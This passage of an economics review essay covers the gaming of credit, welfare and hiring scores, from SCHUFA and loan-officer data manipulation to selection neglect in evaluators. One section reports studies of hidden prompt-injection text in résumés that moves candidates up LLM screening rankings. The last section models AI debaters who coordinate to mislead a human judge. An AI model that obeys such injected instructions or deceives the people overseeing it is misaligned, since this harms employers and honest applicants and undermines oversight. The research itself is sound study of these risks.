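SCHUFA has since gone beyond explaining individual results and launched a score that consumers can calculate themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* in March 2026. The score uses twelve of about 250 possible criteria, according to an article republished by BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry. Consumers receive points for each criterion, and the total falls between 100 and 999. SCHUFA says that consumers and companies now see the same number, and a partner company, bonify, offers tips for improving it.

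Many lenders have yet to adopt the new score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted it, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use it by the end of 2026. A borrower who works to improve the published score may therefore apply to a bank that still uses an older one.

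vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints made between March and May. Some people said they felt forced to consider the score when choosing contracts. One regularly compared prices and complained of losing points for switching providers. Someone who keeps an expensive bank account only to protect their score is manipulating it. Others still couldn't find out why their score had fallen, even though SCHUFA had published the criteria.

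vzbv chose especially striking cases and can't say how common they are. They show that some people feel pressure to respond to the score, but none describes a successful trick. No public evidence of gaming has followed the launch so far, though it is early to expect any. Some criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card, change slowly, and many loans made since March have had little time to go bad. A new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, regulates scoring in more detail from November 2026.

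### Measuring what disclosure costs

Lenders' records could settle much of this dispute. SCHUFA could calculate the new score for people who borrowed before March 2026 and compare their default rate with that of later borrowers who had the same score. If 2 percent of the earlier group and 3 percent of the later group defaulted, the reason might be gaming, but it might also be a weaker economy. The evidence for gaming would be stronger if defaults rose mainly among people who had recently gained points on criteria that are easy to change.

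A randomised trial would give a more reliable answer. A lender could show the weights to a random half of its prospective applicants, as Björkegren and colleagues did with their participants in Kenya, then make real loans and see who repays. The comparison should include people who do not apply, because disclosure may also affect who applies. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $9,000, the lender profits from publishing the rule only if it brings in more than nine extra good loans for each extra bad one. A regulator would also count the errors people find in their files and the money they spend to raise their scores.

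## How much gaming occurs and how much information it destroys

It is only worth hiding a scoring rule or committing to a blunter one if gaming does real damage. The damage depends on how many people game the score, and even more on how much gaming varies from person to person.

Suppose a lender measures savings in months of repayments, and true savings have a standard deviation of one month. If every applicant borrows two extra months' worth for the day of the bank statement, the lender can raise its threshold by two months and make exactly the same decisions as before. If half of the applicants add four months and the other half add none, balances are just as inflated on average, but the lender can't tell who saved the money and who borrowed it. When gaming is unrelated to true savings, the share of the variation in balances that reflects real differences is

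$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true savings})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true savings})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{gaming})}$$

This is 1 in the first case and 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, in the second. In Frankel and Kartik's model, too, gaming destroys information only because people differ in their ability to game. The loss is even greater if the people with the least savings add the most.

Researchers can rarely observe the true feature, so they look for signs of gaming, such as more people than expected just on the favourable side of a threshold, or borrowers defaulting more often than their scores predict.

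### Inflated figures in loan applications

Someone who exaggerates their assets is likely to stop at a round number. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where 20 percent of borrowers fell behind. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

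Near these thresholds, a higher figure is a bad sign, with a likelihood ratio below 1, as in the savings example when every bad applicant forged a statement. If we treat the 25 points as the gap between everyone just above a threshold and everyone just below it, we can also estimate roughly how common misreporting must be. Suppose 20 percent of honest borrowers fall behind. Even if every misreporter falls behind, misreporters must make up about 30 percent of the people just above the threshold to produce that gap. For unverified assets, they must make up at least half.

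This method detects only borrowers who inflate their assets to just above a round number. It misses a borrower who reports $60,000 as $87,300. Garmaise also found that misreporting was most frequent in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital, so a lender that marked down everyone's assets by the same amount would be too harsh in some places and too lenient in others. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) also links falsified borrower information to low-documentation mortgages, using loans from a major US mortgage bank.

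The way people fill in a form can be informative even when they tell the truth. In *The Luxury of Rounding*, Hu and Kraft (2026) report that borrowers on a large online lending platform who requested non-round amounts repaid worse than standard data predicted. They attribute this to tight budgets, which give people more reason to work out exactly what they need. The platform's interest rates didn't reflect this pattern. A lender could start using it, but applicants can easily round their requests, so the clue would probably stop working once they heard about it.

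Surveys of altered documents, such as the Australian one mentioned at the beginning, usually don't link the documents to repayment, so they can't show how much information the alterations destroy.

Sometimes the lender's own staff game the score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a major European bank where loan officers entered each customer's data and received a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system refused every application with a rating worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a refusal, but they could change the data and request a new rating. Their bonus, up to 25 percent of their salary, depended on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid. The study covers 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010. One of the bank's systems recorded every attempt, which most officers didn't know.

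In one case, an officer entered a customer's debts as €23,000 and got a rating of 12, a refusal because the cut-off was 11. The officer reduced the debts to €10,000, raised the monthly income by €50, and got an 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, got another refusal, went back to €10,000, and booked the loan.

Officers made the most attempts on applications first rated just past the cut-off, where trying again mattered most. While the cut-off was 14, they averaged 2.09 attempts for applications first rated 14 and 3.23 for those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank moved the cut-off to 11, and the jump moved too, with an average of 1.93 attempts at 11 and 2.76 at 12.

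Among loans that ended up exactly at the cut-off, the number of attempts predicted default. Some of these attempts may have been honest corrections, but those alone shouldn't produce that pattern.

| Final rating | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (the cut-off in 2008) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11 (the cut-off from 2009) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

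Two notches inside the cut-off, the difference almost disappeared. It was about half a percentage point in 2008 and slightly negative from 2009.

A stricter cut-off can't separate two customers with the same final rating and different risks, but the bank could have used their first ratings to do so. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and that later changes to it did not. Using the first rating would have worked at least until officers realised and started adjusting the figures before their first attempt, which some may already have been doing. Loans from officers who had recently used the system most were more likely to default, perhaps because these officers had learned from practice to reach the cut-off in fewer attempts.

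The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), adds that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that those with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### A default model that failed without forged scores

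A score can become less reliable even if nobody falsifies it. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) during a period when lenders increasingly sold them to investors. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to seek information that isn't in the documents, such as whether the borrower is about to lose a job. Investors can't verify such information, so they pay only for what the documents show. A lender that plans to sell therefore has little reason to look beyond the documents, and the people who get loans at any given credit score become riskier.

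To test this, they fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model used credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and other recorded features. They then used it to predict how many loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. Lenders sold about 70 percent of subprime loans in that later period. The model predicted that about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did.

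Later loans did even worse, partly because house prices fell. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions were too low, on average.

| Year of the loans | Model from 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model that also knows later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model helped, but each new version was based on borrowers from before the latest change. The model in the last column also used house prices from two years later, which nobody making loans in 2006 knew, and it still predicted too few defaults. When Rajan and colleagues used the same method to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before the change, the average error was close to zero.

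The model's errors were larger for people with low credit scores and for people who borrowed a large share of the house's value, so the lender could not have corrected them by adding a constant. The model also lost much of its ability to predict which loans would default. Its pseudo R², a measure of fit, fell from 7 percent for the original loans to about 3 percent for loans from 2001 and 1 percent for those from 2006, and a uniform error would not have lowered it. New weights might have restored some of the lost ability.

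Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had gamed their credit scores. A score that a borrower had raised temporarily should fall soon after the loan. They found that such falls were more common among people with high scores, whereas the model failed mostly for people with low ones, so gaming by borrowers is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The version published in 2015 puts more emphasis on strategic behaviour by lenders, which for an investor is a form of selection. Lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the features investors saw, even if other information suggested a worse borrower.

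### Colombia's poverty score after officials learned the formula

Welfare agencies face the opposite problem from lenders, because applicants want to look poorer than they are. In the 1990s Colombia began using a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Families in towns and cities qualified with a score of 47 or less. Municipal staff interviewed each household and entered the answers into the central government's computer program, which calculated the score. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

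*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Before 1998, there was no clear break in the scores at the eligibility threshold of 47. From 1998 on, many more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

Most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered a score had usually changed the answers and not the final number. Camacho and Conover therefore looked for places and months in which unusually many families had almost identical answers. They identified about 415,000 people, 97 percent of whom scored below the threshold, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31.

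They also tested more innocent explanations for the cluster of scores below 47. The formula itself doesn't produce one. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to look poor, show no break at 47. The municipalities didn't shift their interviews to poorer neighbourhoods over time. The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. This suggests that politicians were trading low scores for votes.

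Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. If everyone who should have qualified did, a quarter of the people with qualifying scores should not have had them. A score below 47 therefore became weaker evidence of poverty, but a score above 47 remained good evidence that a family was not poor by the formula's standard, because nobody had a reason to raise a score.

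Lowering the threshold to 40 would not have solved the problem. Officials who knew the formula could have aimed for 39, and poor families with honest scores between 40 and 47 would have lost their insurance. The important difference between families was whether they had a helpful official, which the score didn't measure.

This case is weaker evidence against publishing a formula than its timing suggests. The government gave the formula to the officials who processed the answers, so we can learn little from it about what happens when only applicants know the formula. The reward for a low score was also growing at the time. Many people had at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify and only gradually learned that the score decided. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire with a secret formula in 2003, and Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating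 that questionnaire too.

### Hidden text in résumés

Employers increasingly use software to read résumés, and some applicants add text that the software reads but a human can't see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ for hidden text and flagged 2,030, or about 1 percent. In more than 90 percent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained extra qualifications, such as lists of skills. In the rest, it contained instructions to the software.

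The longer of their two datasets covers July 2019 to December 2025. The flagged share of résumés was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent through 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. People were therefore hiding text from employers before language models became common, probably to get past programs that search for keywords. In the second dataset, which starts in July 2024, the share also fell, but the estimated number of résumés with hidden text kept growing because more people applied.

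Zhang and colleagues describe 1 percent as a cautious lower limit, but I would treat it as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. When they checked a sample of this detector's flags by hand, about one in seven were mistaken, which would lower the share to about 0.9 percent. They also checked 100 résumés that neither of their two detectors had flagged and found no hidden text. But even if 2 percent of such résumés had hidden text, a sample of 100 could easily include none of them, so the true share could be well above 1 percent.

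Even a small share of applicants with hidden text can matter when few applicants are selected. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software selects 50 for an interview, and 10 applicants have hidden text. If the hidden text gets all 10 selected, they take a fifth of the places. Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview or a job, so it is unknown whether anything like this happens. They also could not tell how many of the hidden skills were real. An applicant who hides a true list of skills may only be making sure that the software finds them.

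In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job, after adding either a line of self-praise or an instruction to prefer the candidate to one or more of them. When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé had the extra line, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved it up by about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini moved it up by about two places for an instruction and less than one for self-praise. The benefit shrank as more candidates added the line, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once eight of the ten had it.

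The decline in average gain is less reassuring than it sounds, because part of it is arithmetic. If one of ten equal candidates adds the line and takes first place, the gain is 4.5 places on average. If eight add it and take the top eight places, their average gain is one place, and if all ten add it, the average gain must be zero. The candidates were also identical in quality, so the ranking contained no information about quality that the manipulation could destroy.

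In a second test, more relevant to employers, half of the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. With DeepSeek, a single instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by an average of 6.5 places, enough to move from the lower half of the list to near the top. With GPT-4o-mini, the average was 2.6 places. In each test of this mixed group, Baxi and colleagues added the instructions only to strong candidates or only to weak ones, so they did not test whether the right order returns when everyone uses the trick. The experiment also covers only one job and two models that are no longer among the best.

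### When written applications stop carrying a signal

Job applicants can look better without hidden text by having a language model write a polished application that addresses every detail of a job advertisement. An employer who used to take such an application as a sign of a good worker may no longer learn anything from it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates the effect on hiring.

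Galdin and Silbert used data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. The sample contains about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task. Proposals that were nearly copies of the same worker's other proposals got no credit for being tailored. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and sending the application.

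Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, workers who spent more time on a proposal wrote better-tailored ones and were more likely to complete the job successfully. On jobs that paid between $30 and $250, a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

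These comparisons can't show how much worse hiring became because of the lost signal, since language models also changed the work itself. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, which describes how workers and employers make decisions and uses data to estimate the quantities behind those decisions. In simplified notation, a worker with ability a, for whom doing the job costs c, chooses a price b and an effort e to maximise

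$$P(\text{hired}\mid b,e)\,(b-c)-k(e,a)$$

The first part is the expected profit from the job, and k is the cost of writing the proposal. The central assumption is that effort costs able workers less, so they put in more effort and send better proposals on average, though luck also affects proposal quality. Employers see the price, the proposal and the worker's record on the platform, but not ability or effort. They form a belief about each worker's ability and hire the one who offers the best value, or nobody. In equilibrium, their beliefs are correct given how workers behave, so the hiring pattern is a fixed point.

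The researchers can observe how the chance of being hired changes with price and effort. They assume that workers know this too, and work backwards from workers' choices to their costs. For example, suppose one more minute of writing would raise the chance of being hired by 2 percentage points, and the job would bring a profit of $50. The extra minute is then worth $1, so if a worker stops at this point, another minute must cost that worker about $1. From this cost of effort, the researchers infer the worker's ability. They infer the cost of doing the job from prices in a similar way. They can then estimate what employers believed about each proposal and how much they were willing to pay for ability.

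The quality of a proposal had an estimated correlation of 0.55 with the worker's ability, so in a linear prediction it accounted for about 30 percent of the variance in ability. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3 percent. To employers, a worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more than one at the 20th.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals, so that employers saw only prices and workers' records. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers lost partly because doing the job tends to cost them slightly more, which hurts them when employers choose mainly on price.

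The financial effects were smaller. Average wages fell by 5 percent and workers' total benefit by 4 percent. Employers gained less than 1 percent on average, because they got less able workers but also paid less. An employer whose job needs a very good worker may still be worse off.

The simulation assumes that written applications carry no information, which may be more extreme than what has happened. It also holds everything else fixed, although employers could introduce tests or look more closely at past work. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) study such adjustments using data from the same platform. Galdin and Silbert infer ability from how workers behave, so their results depend on the assumption that effort is easier for able workers. The average winning price fell by about 5 percent after ChatGPT's release, from $113 to $108, which is consistent with the simulation. But applications per job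 more than doubled at the same time, and stronger competition alone could have lowered prices.

This case also complicates the rule that gaming does no harm when everyone can do it equally well. Differences between people remain if everyone adds the same amount to their savings, but they disappear if a writing tool gives everyone an equally good proposal. Proposals used to be informative because writing a good one took weak workers more effort. Once nobody needs to make that effort, no new threshold can make proposals informative again.

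### Telling a shifted score from lost information

An evaluator can distinguish the two by checking how often a randomly chosen good applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose good and bad applicants are equally common, good applicants score two points higher on average, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Gaming raises the average score by one point in each of the last three rows of the table.

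| Who gains from gaming | Chance that the good applicant scores higher |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.92 |
| Everyone, by one point | 0.92 |
| Half of each type, by two points | 0.84 |
| All bad applicants, by two points | 0.50 |

Lenders can use repayment records, but not the average score, to distinguish these cases. If gaming has only raised every score by the same amount, say 50 points, borrowers who score 650 now default at the rate that borrowers who scored 600 used to. If it has destroyed information, default rates at high and low scores have moved closer together.

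The effect of hidden text in résumés is unknown, but none of the other five cases is a pure shift.

| Case | What happened to the score | Would a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets just above round numbers | Higher figures went with worse borrowers | No, but verifying the assets could help |
| Loan data entered again | Two groups with different risks got the same rating | No, but the first rating still separated them |
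| Subprime default model | Predictions were too low, most of all for weak borrowers | Only in part |
| Colombia's poverty score | Low scores became unreliable and high ones did not | No |
| Hidden text in résumés | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tailored job proposals | Differences between applicants largely disappeared | No |

This list probably makes gaming look more destructive than it usually is, because researchers notice a break at a threshold or a model that fails badly. A small shift that affects everyone leaves no such sign, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

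To sort new cases, an evaluator needs a value of the feature recorded before anyone had a reason to change it. The European bank had its officers' first entries, and Colombia had household surveys that were not used to make decisions. A lender could compare the balance on a bank statement with the average balance over the previous year.

A lender also needs to know what happens to people it would normally reject. If it only sees repayments from people above its threshold, it can't tell whether those below have become more or less likely to repay. It could find out by approving a small random share of them, though some of those loans would go bad.

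To measure how much information hidden text in résumés destroys, employers would have to link it to interviews, hiring and later performance. Even a large dataset might not be enough. If employers hired 5 percent of the 2,030 flagged applicants, there would be about 100 people to study. If 75 percent of comparable hires do well, a success rate of 60 percent among those 100 would be clear evidence that hidden text misleads employers, but 70 percent could easily be chance.

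## Whether human and machine evaluators discount selected evidence

An evaluator who knows that applicants choose what to send still has to consider which documents are missing. Unraveling, in which evaluators end up treating silence as the worst news, happens only if they do this thoroughly. In laboratory experiments, many people instead show *selection neglect*, treating the evidence they see as if nobody had chosen it.

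### Reading silence too kindly

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling with a simple game in which a sender could show private information to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders showed good news and hid bad news. How much they hid depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

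Even moderate neglect stops the chain of disclosure. In the earlier example, students had grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and could show them to an employer or stay silent. Suppose the employer's estimate for a silent student gives weight χ to the average of all students, 3.0, and the rest to the true average of the silent ones. If everyone above T discloses, the silent average (2 + T)/2, and a student exactly at T is indifferent when

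$$T=(1-\chi)\,\frac{2+T}{2}+3\chi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{2(1+2\chi)}{1+\chi}$$

With no neglect (χ = 0), the disclosure threshold T is 2.0 and every student discloses. If χ is one half, T rises to 2.67, and the third of students below it stay silent. The employer then estimates the silent students' average at 2.67, when it is actually 2.33.

A partly filled file should also make an evaluator suspicious. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose either one or two attributes. When they could disclose two, they revealed more unfavorable information, because they expected receivers to distrust anyone who showed one attribute and hid the other. Receivers did not become more sceptical. A borrower who sends a good payslip and no bank statement may therefore avoid suspicion more often than borrowers expect.

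### Numbers that aren't on the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants knew exactly how the evidence was selected. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. They first saw one of the numbers at random and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

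In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the missing ones, and its median answer was 110. The median was 120 among people who had to account for the missing numbers themselves.

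Enke scores each answer on a scale where 0 is the Bayesian estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. The mean score was about one half, but few people consistently made half the correction for the missing numbers. In the three main versions of the experiment, 150 of 224 participants were not close to Bayesian, and 51 of these typically ignored the missing numbers completely. Just over half of all participants followed a stable pattern across tasks, and 87 percent of those either corrected fully or not at all. If loan officers differ in the same way, a borrower's result depends on which officer reviews the file. If a bank told all its officers to mark down selected evidence by the average error, those who already correct fully would become too harsh.

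Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80 percent of people got the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100. In another version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random. Each hidden number should count as 100, so if the visible ones average 120, the best estimate is 110. Many participants still answered with the visible average, which shows that they left out the numbers they couldn't see even when no one had a reason to hide them.

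An on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Neglect was also lower when the visible numbers were easier to average, even though the missing ones were no easier to work out. Enke's explanation is that people busy with a calculation are less likely to think of what it leaves out.

One group first solved six practice tasks, with feedback on the true average after each, but still neglected the missing numbers as much as the others did. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues, who found too little scepticism specifically when repeated feedback was absent. One possible reason is that people in Enke's task learn that they were wrong but not why. A receiver who keeps learning that silent senders had bad news can see the pattern directly.

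Neglect can also do more harm when the people selecting the evidence are skilled. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, had participants learn about investments from other people's outcomes, and found that the bias was worse when those people were more sophisticated. A new lender that studies its rivals' loans faces a similar problem. If 80 percent of all applicants would repay and the rivals approve people at random, their repayment rate will be 80 percent. If the rivals are good at turning away bad borrowers, their rate may be 95 percent. A newcomer that expects the same rate from all applicants will lose more money the better its rivals are at screening.

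### Correct updating with a wrong model

People who neglect selection may be following Bayes' rule perfectly. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study a receiver who averages whatever evidence is on display:

$$a=\frac{\eta\,a_0+\sum_{i\text{ shown}}v_iX_i}{\eta+\sum_{i\text{ shown}}v_i}$$

Here a₀ is the receiver's estimate before seeing any evidence, η is the weight on it, and vᵢ is the weight on item Xᵢ. Cao and Sun prove that this is the Bayesian estimate for someone who holds three beliefs: the truth is normally distributed around a₀, each item is normally distributed around the truth, and which items appear is independent of the truth and the items' values. The weights are then proportional to the precisions (inverse variances) of these distributions. Only the third belief concerns selection. It is a version of the assumption that, in Grünwald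 and Halpern's analysis, lets an evaluator take messages at face value.

Suppose an advocate holds 20 observations, four of them equal to 9 and sixteen equal to 4, and shows only the 9s. A receiver who starts with an estimate of 5 and weights it equally with each item shown arrives at (5 + 4 × 9)/5 = 8.2. A receiver who knows that there are 20 observations and that the advocate shows every 9 can work out that the other sixteen are 4s and that the average is 5. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, so telling the first receiver to use it would change nothing, but asking what happened to the other sixteen observations might change that receiver's estimate.

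An institution can sometimes protect such a receiver without changing how they think. In an example by Cao and Sun, two opposed advocates each hold the same number of observations, a fifth of them 9s and the rest 4s, so the true average is again 5. If one advocate fills half of the display with 9s and the other fills the other half with 4s, the displayed average is 6.5. If instead each observation has its own reserved slot, which stays empty when its owner withholds it, the advocate showing 9s can fill only a fifth of their slots, while the one showing 4s can fill four fifths. The display then contains 20 percent 9s and 80 percent 4s, and its average is 5.

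This result holds for large pools of evidence, but the estimate is less precise than if both sides had shown everything. In this example, Cao and Sun's formula gives a variance 36 percent higher. The result also requires an opponent who wants the opposite decision, and a loan application has no such opponent.

As a simplification, Cao and Sun assume a receiver who ignores selection entirely. They interpret the findings of Jin and colleagues, along with a newer experiment, as evidence that people partly correct for selection. In the newer experiment, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose what to show from a larger pool of checkable evidence, and the theory's main qualitative predictions held.

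### Too much suspicion

People can also discount evidence too heavily. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied managers who could base a decision on prediction market prices. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price reflects what they jointly know about its probability. Someone who wants a particular decision may trade to move the price. When such manipulators were present, managers made too little use of the information in prices. Suspicion of manipulators also led to worse decisions, even when there were none.

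The manipulators made prices less informative. But in an earlier version of the study, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2019) report that decision makers could still have gained by following the prices. Many ignored the prices or acted against them.

Enke's participants may have neglected the missing numbers because they never thought of them, while Choo and colleagues' managers were thinking about possible manipulation from the start. If so, a warning can turn neglect into excessive doubt. Enke's hint avoided this, perhaps because it pointed to specific missing numbers that people could fill in. A general warning about fraud gives an evaluator a reason to doubt the evidence but no indication of how much to doubt it.

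In the savings example, lending to everyone with savings earns $180,000 if nobody forges a bank statement, and a lender that wrongly suspects forgery gives up that profit. If half of the bad applicants without savings forge a statement, the same policy loses $450,000. If these are the only two possibilities, the lender should refuse when it puts the probability of widespread forgery above 180/630, or about 29 percent. A lender can therefore be right to refuse even if it thinks widespread forgery is unlikely, and refusing is an error only if the lender has overestimated that probability.

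Too much trust is also easier for the lender to discover than too much suspicion, because it leads to defaults. A lender that refuses everyone gets no repayment records that could prove its suspicion wrong.

### How employers responded to AI-written letters

In April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com changed how useful cover letters were as a signal to employers by introducing a tool that writes a letter for a specific job with one click. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how well a letter was tailored by how closely its key words matched those in the job post.

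Workers used the tool for about 17 percent of all applications. Access to it made cover letters better tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been generic, so applicants' letters differed less. Employers soon gave tailoring less weight. Before the tool was introduced, letters that were one standard deviation better tailored had a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher, compared with an overall rate of roughly 7 percent. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.24 points.

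| Group | Fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks |
|---|---|
| All letters | 52% |
| Letters written with the tool | 70% |
| Letters written without it | 36% |
| Experienced employers | 51% |
| Inexperienced employers | 29% |

The two figures for employers come from a separate month-by-month estimate that accounts for the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which may be why both are below the overall figure of 52 percent. The overall figure compares the market before and after the tool was introduced, without a comparison market that lacked the tool, so it could include some of GPT-4's effect.

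A fall by half could be a reasonable response even though workers used the tool for only a sixth of applications. Suppose that 40 percent of good workers and 10 percent of weak ones used to write well-tailored letters, a likelihood ratio of 4. If 17 percent of each group now use the tool and always produce such a letter, the shares rise to about 50 and 25 percent, and the ratio falls to 2. Employers who can't tell the letters apart have to discount them all, including those that workers wrote themselves. The larger fall for letters written with the tool suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them.

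Employers may have discounted tailoring too little when choosing whom to contact. Galdin and Silbert found that tailoring stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job. Consistent with that finding, the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared in Cui and colleagues' data, but half of the link between tailoring and callbacks remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure tailoring differently and Galdin and Silbert's data run a year longer. Letters may still have carried some information in the first few months.

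Cui and colleagues classed employers as experienced if they had hired someone on the platform before the tool arrived. These employers had also relied more on tailoring at first. Afterward, both groups gave it almost the same weight, so experience seems to have shown mainly in how much employers reduced that weight. Employers can't have learned much from bad hires, because few on the platform hire repeatedly and the shift in weight came within a month. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers who had seen an earlier pool of applicants noticed more easily that polished letters had become common.

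Employers relied more on evidence that is harder to fake. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the platform, became 22 percent stronger. This is sensible for employers but hurts able newcomers, who have no reviews and can no longer stand out by writing a good letter. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, but caution that longer-term effects may differ.

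### Programs and language models as evaluators

A scoring program can neglect selection because of how its designers handle missing data. Designers often replace a missing value with the average of the values that people supplied. Suppose the employer's program does this with grades. If everyone discloses at first and the average is 3.0, the program fills any gap with 3.0, so students below 3.0 stop disclosing. The remaining grades average 3.5, and once the program uses that figure, students below 3.5 stop too. This reverse unraveling continues until almost nobody discloses. A program that treats "missing" as a separate category can avoid this, because it learns from past records how silent applicants turned out.

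Language models read documents for which there may be no such records. In the résumé experiment by Baxi, Xu and colleagues, adding one line of self-praise moved a résumé up the ranking. Weak candidates can add such a line as easily as good ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An evaluator who allowed for this would hardly move the résumé.

That experiment added words, so it did not test selection neglect, which concerns missing evidence. Enke's comparison would also work for language models. A tester could give a model four favorable references and explain that the applicant had six and sent all the favorable ones. In a second version, the tester would provide the same four references and say that the other two were unfavorable. Both versions contain the same information, so a model that corrects for selection should give the applicant the same rating in each.

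Language models can also choose the evidence. One proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than people do is to have several of them debate a question in front of a human judge. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) models a judge who doesn't account for how debaters select their evidence. Each debater knows the right answer and, after hearing the earlier debaters, commits to one of two answers. If they disagree, each presents one piece of evidence per round, and Sornwanee assumes they can always find some, even for a false answer. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer or 1 + λ to the score of the true one, and the judge picks the answer with the higher score after including the initial odds. Debaters mainly want the judge to pick their answer, but they also care slightly about whether the judge is right.

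Suppose true evidence is slightly stronger than false evidence (λ is a little above zero) and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that, in a long enough debate, an even number of debaters will all give the true answer and an odd number will all give the false one. When two debaters disagree, each presents the same number of pieces of evidence, so the stronger evidence wins and lying gains nothing. With three debaters, two liars can present twice as much evidence as one honest debater. If true evidence is instead slightly weaker and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, only an odd number of debaters leads to the truth.

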